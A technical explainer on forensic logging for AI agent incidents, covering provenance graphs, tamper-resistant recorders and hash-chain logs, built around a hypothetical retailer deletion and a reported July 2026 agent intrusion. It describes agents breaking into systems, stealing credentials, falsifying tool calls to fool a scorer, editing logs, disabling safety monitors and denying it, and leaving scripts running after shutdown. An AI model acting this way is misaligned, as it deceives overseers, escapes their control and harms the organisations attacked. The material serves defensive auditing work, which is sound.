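NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and a demonstration project was still being planned in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project will initially cover companies' own agents but not external agents from untrusted sources, so its guidance could help a company in OpenAI's position identify its agents but would do less for one in Hugging Face's. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

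Delegation between agents is harder to standardise. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth was not designed to handle it efficiently, and *AI Identity* reports that NIST and industry groups regard the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to adoption. The problem grows when a chain crosses company boundaries. The IETF's draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that the receiving company must judge authority that another company issued, usually without a prior agreement.

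The IETF is considering a working group on the subject, called AUDIT. On July 6 it declined Kühlewind's 2026 request for a session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but it held one at its November meeting in San Francisco, with privacy and a draft charter on the agenda. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let auditors rebuild the whole chain from the user's intent to the executed action, even if the delegation changes along the way. In reply to the original proposal, Sweeney, a software engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a method outside OAuth, such as cookies or API keys. The retailer has this problem as long as its database accepts the `app_svc` password.

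## Recording what was affected

Once investigators know which run acted and on whose authority, they have to work out everything it touched. They can start with the transcript's list of tool calls, but it often doesn't show everything. A single call can start a script that reads files, changes tables and launches other programs without any of this appearing in the model's output.

Suppose the retailer's `cleanup.py` did more than delete 4,312 customer rows. To log in to the database, it loaded a settings file that also held a token for the company's cloud storage, and it then wrote all the settings, including the token, to a debugging file in a shared folder. It also started a second program that repeats the deletion every hour until the migration. New customers have no orders when they sign up, so this program keeps deleting them after the agent has finished. The transcript contains only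 one command and the result "deleted 4312 rows".

### Effects missing from the transcript

Something similar happened on a larger scale in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An agent installed a control script on the company's dataset workers, the machines that process uploaded datasets. According to OpenAI, the script checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the output to the same dataset. A separate agent later read four of the output files. This agent obtained stolen data without contacting a worker, and its tool calls alone might have looked like ordinary downloads.

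Wijk and colleagues measured how well the surviving transcripts accounted for posts to the agents' message board. They took 100 random messages, looked for the tool call that had written each one, and found it for 93. Two of the other seven came from a period that a container reset had erased from the transcript, and the agent later reasoned about seeing messages it didn't remember sending.

Three more messages were sent after their writers' transcripts ended, one of them about three and a half hours later. Wijk and colleagues traced that message to a background process that posted whenever someone ran `tar`, a program for bundling files. They think the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript is missing, but the container may have kept running after the agent stopped. Other agents deliberately left scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their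 work and shut down, and a few of these scripts succeeded.

A list of tool calls can also overstate the damage. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Even a successful command may change nothing. With `DryRun=True`, for example, a system simulates an action without carrying it out (Fortune, 2026). The log should therefore record effects separately from requests.

### What to record

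| Effect | What to record | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Object, version, and the rows or files returned | The settings file and the customer rows the script loaded |
| Data written | Object and its version before and after, including automatic changes | Customers, plus the addresses and marketing consents that depended on them |
| Data destroyed | A recoverable copy from before the action | A snapshot of all three tables |
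| Credentials | Every credential the agent or its programs could see, and which ones they used | Database password (used), storage token (seen) |
| Outbound connections | Program, destination, time, and amount of data in each direction | The script's connection to the production database |
| Processes | Command, parent process, start and end | The hourly deletion program, still running |
| Files left behind | Location, hash, who can read the file, and when someone removed it | The debugging file in the shared folder |

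Most of these entries have to come from the operating system, the database and the network, because the scaffold doesn't detect the events. Each entry should include the tool call's identifier where possible. If an entry lacks the identifier, investigators can link it to the tool call through the process that the call started.

Reads need particular attention because they usually leave the data unchanged. Investigators can often discover a write by comparing the data with a backup, but they may have no way to discover an unlogged read. The log entry for a read should identify the rows returned as well as the query, since the same query may return different rows later.

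Before allowing a destructive action, the system must save the current state and store it where the agent's credentials can't delete it. The retailer could use a list of deleted customer numbers to identify the customers it had lost, but not to restore their accounts.

Agents may use a credential long after they first see it. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents extracted a key for Hugging Face's private network at 20:18 UTC on July 11 and used it to join that network at 22:59 the next day. A log that recorded only the credentials agents used would not have included the key for almost 27 hours, during which Hugging Face could have cancelled it. As with tokens, a name or fingerprint is enough to identify each credential in the log.

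The destination of a connection may not reveal where the data went. In one case, an agent sent a web page containing code to a public screenshot service. The service's browser ran the code, which fetched data from other sites, and the agent recovered the data from the resulting image. A network log with only host names would show only a visit to the screenshot service. When the full web address is visible, the operator should log it too, with any credentials removed.

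### Tracing causes and effects through a graph

A *provenance graph* connects these records to show what could have influenced what. Its nodes include files, processes, database tables and network connections. Its edges are events, each pointing in the direction that information or control flowed. The edge runs from file to process for a read, from process to file for a write, and from parent to child when one process starts another.

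King and Chen applied this idea to break-ins in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003), which introduced a tool called BackTracker. An investigator gives BackTracker something suspicious, such as an altered file, and it works backwards through the operating system's events to find possible causes. The retailer's graph might include these edges:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 18:49:00 | Agent opens the wiki page | Wiki page → agent |
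| 19:04:00 | Agent writes the script | Agent → `cleanup.py` |
| 19:07:41 | Agent starts the script | Agent → script process |
| 19:07:41 | Process loads the script | `cleanup.py` → script process |
| 19:07:42 | Process loads its settings | Settings file → script process |
| 19:07:43 | Process deletes the rows | Script process → customer table |
| 19:07:44 | Process writes the debugging file | Script process → debugging file |
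| 19:31:00 | Employee edits the wiki page | Employee → wiki page |
| 21:15:00 | Unknown visitor downloads the debugging file | Debugging file → visitor |

The investigator traces backward from the deletion, starting with the customer table at 19:07:43 and reading the events from latest to earliest. An event belongs in the graph if it points to something already there and happened early enough to affect it. The investigator adds the script process first, followed by the settings file, `cleanup.py` and the agent. The wiki page is added last, because the agent opened it before writing the script. The investigator leaves out the employee's edit because it came after the agent had read the page.

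To trace *forward* from the settings file, the investigator starts at 19:07:42 and reads the events in order, adding whatever each affected node then affects. This leads to the script process, the customer table, the debugging file and finally the visitor who downloaded the token. The backward trace from the deletion would miss that visitor because the download didn't cause the deletion. *Enriching Intrusion Alerts Through Multi-Host Causality* (King et al., 2005) added forward tracing and also follows events from one machine to another.

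### How false dependencies multiply

An edge shows only that influence was possible. A link where no influence occurred is a *false dependency*. For example, the script used only the database password from the file, but the forward trace also links the storage token to the customer table because the script loaded the token from the same file before deleting the rows.

False dependencies build up quickly in programs that run for a long time. Suppose an agent keeps one command shell open for 20 tool calls, and in each call the shell reads two files and then writes one. If the recorder treats the shell as a single process, the file written in call *i* could depend on any of the 2*i* files read so far. The total number of possible dependencies is

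*2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420*

If the recorder treats each call separately, and the shell carries nothing over between calls, the total falls to 2 × 20 = 40. The gap widens as investigators trace further, because each file wrongly marked as affected adds the programs that read it and the files those programs write.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013), Lee, Zhang and Xu reduced the problem for ordinary software by dividing long-running programs at their main loops and treating each pass through the loop as a separate unit. Tool calls are a natural place to divide an agent's activity in the same way. Recording individual rows and settings instead of whole tables and files also helps, and would remove the false link between the storage token and the customer table. However, it makes the log larger and creates more work for the systems that write it.

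The model's input usually includes earlier tool results, so one call can still affect another after the shell's activity has been divided. A document from call 1 can influence what the agent writes in call 20 even if no program passed it along. The graph should therefore have a separate kind of edge from each tool result to every model input containing it. The stored inputs show when compaction removed a result, and re-runs can test whether a result that remained made any difference.

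Investigators also have to adapt the filters that keep these graphs readable. One of King and Chen's filters hides files that programs read but nobody changed during the period, since most are standard settings and libraries. In an agent incident, this filter could hide the cause. The retailer's wiki page, for example, was read but not changed on the afternoon of the deletion. The graph should still show anything that reached the model's input.

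### Confirmed, excluded and unresolved

Investigators can rarely determine the full blast radius from graphs and logs, so they should put each possible effect into one of three categories. An effect is *confirmed* if a reliable record shows that it happened. It is *excluded* if investigators have checked evidence that would have revealed it and found no sign of it. Everything else is *unresolved*.

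Suppose the retailer's leaked storage token gave access to 12 data stores. The exposure began at 19:07:44 UTC on November 3, when the script wrote the debugging file, and ended when the retailer cancelled the token on November 6. Nine stores logged every read throughout that period, and the logs from two of them show reads made with the token. The other three stores didn't log reads.

| Data stores | Complete read log? | Reads with the token? | Category |
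|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Confirmed |
| 7 | Yes | No | Excluded |
| 3 | No | Unknown | Unresolved |

The retailer could truthfully announce that it had found evidence of access to two of the 12 stores. But many readers would conclude that the other ten were safe, even though the evidence rules out access to only seven of them.

How much "no evidence of access" means depends on how likely the log was to record an access. Let *p* be the probability of access before anyone checks the log, and *c* the probability that the log would have recorded it. If investigators then find nothing, the probability of access becomes

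*p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)*

The retailer might estimate *p* as 2/9, or 22%, from the stores with complete logs, although the other three stores may differ. With no logging, *c* is 0 and the probability stays at 22%. It falls to 12.5% if *c* is 50%, and to about 0.3% if *c* is 99%.

If a log keeps a random tenth of requests, *c* depends on how many reads the intruder made. The log has a 10% chance of recording a single read, but about an 88% chance of recording at least one of 20. Finding nothing in it is therefore fairly good evidence against bulk copying, but weak evidence against the theft of a single file.

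Before ruling out a data store, the retailer should check that the log covers the whole exposure period and every route to the data, including exports and backups. The period is easy to get wrong. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach distinguishes the recovered campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the activity inside Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half. Investigators who searched only the shorter period could miss about two days in which the leaked credentials were used.

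The retailer should treat the three unresolved stores as exposed when it decides which passwords to replace, but shouldn't report them as confirmed losses. Other records may still show whether data was taken. For example, the storage provider's billing data might show that no data left a store that week.

### The measured impact of the July 2026 incident

Wijk and colleagues' inquiry did not cover the extent of the compromise, so the impact figures come mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Both companies added to their accounts over time. In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face reported access to internal datasets and credentials but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Eleven days later, its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirmed access to five customer datasets and to records of searches on the dataset server, according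 to the summary that Schneier reprints. By July 30, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). Statements about impact should therefore give the date and list what remains unresolved.

On the published evidence, the main findings fall into these categories:

| Possible effect | Category | Basis |
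|---|---|---|
| Agents ran code on Hugging Face's dataset workers | Confirmed for 41 | OpenAI's investigation |
| Agents gained full control of production machines | Confirmed for at least one | OpenAI's investigation |
| Agents downloaded private code | Confirmed for four repositories | OpenAI's investigation |
| Agents read customers' datasets | Confirmed for five | Hugging Face's investigation |
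| Agents altered Hugging Face's container images or published packages | Excluded | Hugging Face verified that they were clean |
| Agents' proposed code change reached Hugging Face's production systems | Excluded | OpenAI reports that nobody merged or deployed it |
| An OpenAI workload ran a container image the agents had substituted | Unresolved | OpenAI found no evidence of this but doesn't state its logging coverage |
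| Outsiders copied stolen data that agents had left in public places | Unresolved | OpenAI describes downloads by other agents only |
| Later agents reused a stolen signing key | Confirmed | OpenAI found that they forged an administrator token with it |

The count of 41 workers is probably a minimum. OpenAI describes the confirmed number rising as the control script reported back from more machines, so the count could miss a worker that ran the script but failed to report. Dubach points out that the figure of five datasets also covers only customer content and leaves out the internal database, credentials, production clusters and source code that the agents reached.

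Hugging Face could rule out changes to its packages by inspecting them, without a complete log of the agents' actions. That method can't rule out reading or copying. Even the code change that Hugging Face ruled out had an effect, because proposing it triggered an automated test that ran the agents' code and sent a signal over the network.

Better log coverage could settle whether other workloads received the agents' substituted image. From July 9, agents put their own container image into OpenAI's package server under the name of a trusted one, so any workload that requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the image. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to show that the server logged every image request until the substitute was removed, and that the agents, who had administrator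 access for part of that time, hadn't altered the log.

The signing key that agents stole from the same server continued to do damage after the theft. The agents that stole it had left it in a part of the server's cache that anyone on the internal network could read without logging in, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. OpenAI notes that the agents that later found these files could create new credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need to keep a program running on the server. A search for suspicious processes could therefore have found nothing while the key was still usable.

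A forward trace from the key would have led investigators to the files in the cache. They would then have had to delete the files and replace the key, since any agent that had already read the files could have kept a copy. OpenAI's timeline for July 19 also lists 956 secrets that agents read from its cloud secrets service, and each needs its own forward trace.

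## Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that gains administrator access to a server can usually change the server's log. Even with less access, it may be able to delete files in its own sandbox, cause the scaffold to store a false result, or turn off a recorder. The log's designer therefore has to work out which records the agent could reach and keep copies where it can't reach them.

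### Four ways a record can fail

| Failure | Example from the retailer | Main design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry later | The agent deletes the line about `cleanup.py` from a log file in its sandbox | Send each entry at once to a store where the agent has no access and the scaffold can only add entries |
| Nobody writes an entry | The scaffold rejects a malformed tool call without logging it | A second recorder elsewhere, and a regular comparison of the two records |
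| The recorder faithfully stores a false input | The transcript shows the agent listing files, but the sandbox ran the deletion | A recorder at the point where the action happens |
| Recording is off | The agent removes the logging code while updating a program | Settings the agent can't change, and a gateway that refuses runs without a working recorder |

Hash chains and anchoring can reveal a later edit, but they can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it.

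The retailer would give each recorder its own account on the log store. The scaffold could add entries to one stream and the sandbox's recorder to another, but neither could change or delete anything. The agent would have no account, and nobody who runs the agents could delete entries on their own. An agent that stole the scaffold's credential could add false entries to the scaffold's stream, but it couldn't alter earlier entries or the other stream.

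In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its coding agents had switched off security alerts, another had removed its monitor and then denied doing so, and several more had launched software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Recording settings should be outside any code an agent may edit, and changing them should require a person's approval. The recorder can also send a short signal every few seconds, so an alarm goes off when the signals stop.

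A gateway can also block an action until the log store confirms that it has saved the action's entry. A fault in the log store would then stop the agents' work, so the retailer might reserve this rule for deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

### Where to put the recorder

| Position | Captures | Misses | Reliable only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's sandbox | Commands, local files and program output in detail | Whatever the agent deletes or a reset removes | The agent leaves the recorder alone |
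| Scaffold | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls as requested, results as returned | What a script does once it starts | The scaffold works correctly and the sandbox returns true results |
| Tool or network gateway | Requests that pass through it, with their times and credentials | Activity inside the sandbox, and traffic that takes another route | The agent can't avoid the gateway or take it over |
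| Operating system kernel | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Events on other machines, and the agent's reasons | The agent can't take control of the kernel |
| Model provider | The requests it received and the model's replies | What the tools did, except as the scaffold reported it | The provider keeps its copy and will share it |
| Affected service | The change itself, with the login and time | The agent's instructions and reasoning, and often which agent acted | The agent hasn't taken control of the service |

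Programs rely on the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, to open files, start other programs or use the network. The kernel is a good place for a recorder because a recorder there doesn't depend on the agent or the scaffold to report what happened.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a recorder with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. The recorder follows the agent's process and all its descendants. It also captures the agent's traffic with the model by reading it in the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. It uses three clues to link each model reply to the events that followed: which process started which, whether an event came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether a file name or command in the reply reappears in the event.

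At the retailer, the script process started 86 milliseconds after the scaffold sent the tool call, so timing alone would suggest a link between the two. The script opened its settings file later, but AgentSight could still connect that event to the agent through the chain of processes. But if the script had asked the machine's scheduler to run the hourly deletion, the new process would have descended from the scheduler, and a recorder that follows only the agent's descendants would have missed it.

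AgentSight slowed Claude Code only slightly on three coding tasks, by between 0.4% and 4.9%, or 2.9% on average, although Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without. In one case study, hidden text on a web page led an agent to send a system's password file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second AI model that read them identified the attack.

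Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries that AgentSight watches as "tamper-proof", but no agent attacked the recorder in their three case studies. OpenAI reports that on July 9, 2026, an agent gained root access, or full control, on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A recorder in that machine's kernel would no longer have been safe. Ten days later, agents gained root access on a machine beneath one of the Artifactory containers. A recorder should therefore run at least one layer below the agent, and its entries should leave the machine immediately.

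The agents' takeover of Artifactory showed that a gateway needs the same protection. OpenAI is now adding sensors on host machines and a common monitoring baseline for networks and access controls. It advises other organisations to use several independent controls, because models may attack the controls.

### False tool calls and lost activity in July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with their transcripts to fool the benchmark's scorer. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, with false content recorded for some tool calls. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had edited these entries after they were written, so a hash chain would have verified them.

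All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The investigators would have expected to find some moderately serious cases if agents had also falsified their transcripts on a large scale, but they can't rule that out. The preparations for the false calls appeared in the transcripts, so investigators can treat an agent's later tool calls with suspicion.

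Agents also edited log files inside their own containers. The edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different mechanism recorded those. Some agents realised this, and one described the local log as "Not source of truth". The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in the authoritative copy. However, their inquiry stopped at July 13, and agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems over the following week.

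Container resets did more damage to the authoritative copy than these edits. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased about 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the message board. Their initial calculation gave 7.5% of running time, which they considered too high. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders can't check the adjustment. Some agents hoped to trigger a reset to clear incriminating entries. The investigators saw no evidence that any succeeded, but a successful attempt could have erased that evidence.

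The log store should never roll back with the sandbox. After a reset, the scaffold should add an entry recording the time, the state it restored and the last sequence number before the reset, then continue the numbering from there. Investigators would then have a record of both the discarded activity and the agent's second attempt.

The message board survived the resets because it was outside the containers, but agents could still reach it. By the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they can't rule it out.

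### Whether OpenAI's account conflicts with the inquiry's

In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. But it says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. If the monitors receive the same transcripts as the investigators, this claim seems incompatible with the 96 transcripts containing false tool calls.

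Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the recorder wrote it. The inquiry found no such case either. The monitors may also use a separate log that contained the real commands. OpenAI doesn't identify the log it means, and Wijk and colleagues could only guess that a scorer would have read transcripts like theirs. The claim is easier to accept for graders, because the scorer in this evaluation didn't read transcripts.

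The narrower meaning seems most likely, but it is only partly reassuring, because a monitor that reads an unaltered record of a false tool call still gets false information unless the agent's reasoning reveals the deception. OpenAI says the models were very explicit about these attempts in their reasoning, so a monitor might well have noticed. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the discrepancy. OpenAI could settle the matter by looking up the false calls in its monitors' log and reporting whether the log shows the command the agent appeared to request, the one that ran, or both.

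### Comparing the command requested with the command run

Suppose the retailer's agent had falsified its tool call, so that the transcript showed it listing the files in a folder. The transcript would be consistent in itself, with a harmless command followed by a plausible result. Records from the host machine and the database would contradict it:

| Recorder | Time (UTC) | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 19:07:41.218 | Requests `ls /work` |
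| Host machine | 19:07:41.304 | Starts `python3 /work/cleanup.py` |
| Database | 19:07:43 | Deletes 4,312 rows |
| Scaffold | 19:07:45.006 | Receives a list of two files |

A program can look for such contradictions automatically. If *R* is the set of commands in the scaffold's record and *E* is the set that the host machine recorded as starting, the program computes

*R − E* (requested but never run) and *E − R* (run but never requested)

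In an honest run, both should be empty. Here `ls /work` is in the first set and the Python command is in the second.

One tool call can start hundreds of processes, so the program should compare only the first process of each call and assign the rest to it. The sandbox may also start routine programs of its own. The operator should list these before an incident, or investigators may be tempted to explain away an awkward mismatch as routine. The comparison should not rely on the call's identifier alone, because a compromised sandbox could attach the right identifier to the wrong command.

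The two recorders must also get their information separately. If the host machine's recorder copied the command from the scaffold, both records would contain `ls /work`. The recorders should have separate credentials and preferably run on separate machines. AgentSight uses one program to capture both model traffic and system events, so an agent that took over that program could falsify both.

A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong, and a fault in the scaffold can cause one as easily as an attack can. A third record often shows which one is wrong. In this case, the database's entry supports the host machine's, because listing files can't delete customers.

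### Auditing a record that the scaffold writes about itself

Most agent software has no second record to compare. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an audit log that the software only adds to, and the other 13 have no such audit log. The title refers to the courtroom principle that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove what it did.

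The team tested whether hashes solve the problem by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and making its scaffold write false records. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because nobody had changed them after the scaffold wrote them.

False or incomplete records also arise without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to send a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of one set of 28 runs, it rejected replies for this or a similar reason, and the records of those runs still looked complete.

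Dai and colleagues then tested whether careful readers could spot a false record. They took 115 records of coding tasks and made one change in a copy of each, by removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. Three AI models and groups of three people judged whether each record had been altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
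| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

If one record in ten were false, only about half of the records Claude flagged would actually be false, and fewer than a fifth of those Gemini flagged. The models were much better at understanding the runs, and correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of them. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A confident, correct summary from an AI reader is therefore not evidence that the record is sound.

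A second record worked far better. The team placed one recorder between the scaffold and the model, and another where the scaffold's commands started programs and changed files. The scaffold couldn't write to either record, and its only network connection went through the recording gateway. A program then looked for entries that were missing from the scaffold's record or appeared only there.

In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using comparison rules the team had fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms. In an earlier test on unfamiliar records, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules fixed beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The team reduced these false alarms to one by adding exceptions after reading the records. Operators should therefore expect false alarms with a new log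 format and test their exceptions on records they didn't use to write them.

The team also asked an AI model that knew the rules to invent entries the program would miss. The model succeeded 35 times by repeating genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. After the team changed the rules so that each entry in the second record could be used to confirm only one entry in the scaffold's record, all 50 further attempts failed.

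Another experiment shows why the position of the second recorder matters. The team changed the results of failing software tests to passes before they reached either the model or the scaffold's record. The recorder of model traffic stored the false results because the scaffold had sent them. But the recorder of programs had stored each test's *exit code*, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit codes exposed the false results in all 11 runs that had a failing test to hide, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

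An exit code shows only whether a program failed, so it wouldn't reveal a change from "deleted 4312 rows" to "deleted 12 rows". The last tool result of a run is particularly easy to alter undetected, because the scaffold never sends it back to the model, so the recorder of model traffic has no copy. The experiments also covered only five scaffolds and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how many false alarms a run lasting days would produce.

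The method also depends on the operator being honest. A company that controls both the scaffold and the second record could rewrite the logs from both after an incident. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched their own record. A company that runs its own model has no such outside copy, so it needs another way to prove that it hasn't rewritten its logs.

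## Making alteration and deletion detectable

A company that controls every copy of its logs can still make later changes to them detectable. Most of the methods are older than AI agents, and each addresses a weakness in a simpler method.

### Chaining the entries

A *hash chain* gives each entry a hash that depends on both the entry and the previous hash:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is entry *i*, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

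Suppose someone at the retailer wants the deletion to look smaller and changes "deleted 4312 rows" in entry 84 to "deleted 12 rows". With invented hashes of four characters, the chain might look like this:

| Entry | Content after the change | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | Run `cleanup.py` | 6d20 | 6d20 |
| 84 | "deleted 12 rows" | b7f3 | 52c8 |
| 85 | Agent reports that the job is done | 19ae | e04b |

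The first mismatch, at entry 84, shows where to look. The chain also covers the stored inputs and outputs, because the entries contain their hashes.

The checker must hash the same bytes that the recorder hashed. Two programs can write the same entry with its fields in different orders, which changes the hash and looks like tampering. Sharif's draft format, which stores entries as JSON text, therefore requires each entry to be in a standard form before hashing.

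Computing a hash chain requires no secret, however, so anyone who controls the whole log can edit entry 84, replace the stored hashes with 52c8 and e04b, and recompute the rest. The new chain is as valid as the old one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents that uses this kind of chain, acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal the rewrite.

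### Keys that the recorder erases

Even if the recorder used an HMAC with a secret key instead of a plain hash, an agent that took over the recorder's machine would find the key there and could recompute the entire chain.

*Forward-secure* keys limit the damage by changing after every entry. The recorder computes a tag for the entry, derives the next key and erases the old one:

*tagᵢ = HMAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ)*, then *Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)*

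An agent that takes over after entry 85 finds only *K₈₆*. It can't feasibly reverse the hash function to get *K₈₄*, so it can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 84.

Bellare and Yee proposed such keys for audit logs in a 1997 technical report and returned to them in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a complete logging scheme built on the same principle. The recorder shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere, which can derive all the later keys and check every tag. Each entry also has its own encryption key, so the trusted machine can let an investigator read selected entries but not change them.

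Schneier and Kelsey point out that nothing can protect entries written after a takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. They also consider the scheme unnecessary if the machine has a reliable connection and can send each entry elsewhere immediately. A scaffold in a data centre usually can, so forward-secure keys are most useful for recorders that work offline or have to hold entries for a while.

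Erasing a key can be difficult on the machines that agents use. A snapshot of a virtual machine's memory includes the current key, and anyone who restores the snapshot can derive every later key. Operators often snapshot and reset sandboxes, so the recorder should run on a machine that they don't snapshot.

The first key needs the most protection, because whoever has it can forge the whole log. If the retailer keeps it, the tags protect the log from the agent but prove little to a customer who distrusts the retailer. With digital signatures, the recorder signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey said that a later version of the scheme, which used signatures, was far more practical.

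The private key should be in a separate signing service that the agent can't reach. Even then, the retailer could use the service to sign a rewritten log, so signatures alone don't settle a dispute with the retailer.

### Cut-off endings and crashes

An agent that deletes the final entries, 84 and 85, along with their tags leaves a shorter log that still passes every check. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) calls this a truncation attack and considers it a natural choice for an intruder, because the last entries before a break-in are most likely to show how it happened.

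They also describe an attack on checkers that verify only the final tag. Suppose the agent takes over after entry 85, alters entry 80 and recomputes the chain. It can't repair tags 80 to 85, but it can use the key it found to write entry 86 with a tag that is valid for the altered chain. A checker therefore has to verify every tag.

Their remedy for truncation is to combine all the tags into one. In a simple version, the recorder keeps a running tag

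*Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ HMAC(Kᵢ, eᵢ)*

where ⊕ combines two tags bit by bit. The recorder stores only the latest value. To shorten the log to entry 83, the agent would need *T₈₃*, which the recorder has overwritten, and the agent can't work backwards to it without the erased keys.

A crash can also cut off a log, so a missing end doesn't prove tampering. Sharif's draft calls for a closing entry that contains the number of entries and a hash covering the whole session. If the agent crashes first, a monitoring system should write a substitute. Investigators should treat a substitute only as evidence that the original ending is missing, since the monitoring system may be unable to determine the cause.

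The recorder should also register each run elsewhere when the run starts. Schneier and Kelsey include this step so that an intruder can't delete a whole log and claim it never existed. If the recorder then reports its entry count every minute, a log with 79 entries can't pass as complete when the last reported count was 81.

After a crash, the recorder should keep any half-written entry and start a new chain whose first entry contains the last valid hash. The recorder also needs a new starting key if the old one was only in memory. Saving each key to disk would make restarting easier, but it could leave copies for an intruder to recover.

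### Sealing events quickly enough

If a log has only a single running tag, a failed check doesn't show which entry changed. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes Nitro, a recorder that runs inside the Linux kernel using eBPF and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running tag. A checker can use these copies to find how much of the log is intact, and the encryption prevents an intruder from presenting an old copy as the final tag.

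Nitro is also designed to close the gap between an event and its sealing. Many recorders queue events and process them later, so an intruder who gains control in the meantime can edit the queue. Nitro computes the tag and replaces the key as soon as the event occurs. This works only if Nitro finishes before the intruder has full control of the machine, which Zhao and colleagues assume it will.

An overloaded recorder may also drop entries. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost 0% to 2.2% of log data. QuickLog2, which Nitro's developers consider the best earlier tamper-evident system, lost 31% to 98%. Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs.

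Even a 2% loss matters, because the missing entries could include the one that started `cleanup.py`. And if the recorder loses an entry after adding it to the running tag, the log will fail its check even if nobody has altered it. The recorder should therefore count and report its losses.

Nitro is fast partly because each processor core has its own key and tag. A machine with 36 cores then holds about 1.2 KB of secrets, compared with 3.2 MB for an earlier system called KennyLoggings, so an attacker has less to steal. However, the tags establish the order of events only within each core.

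### Short proofs from a tree

To prove that entry 84 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the retailer would have to supply a hash of every later entry. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the recorder computes

*p = H(a ‖ b)*, *q = H(c ‖ d)*, *root = H(p ‖ q)*

To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the retailer gives the checker the entry, *d* and *p*. The checker hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *q*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result matches the root the checker already has, the entry is genuine. The checker learns nothing about the other entries except their hashes.

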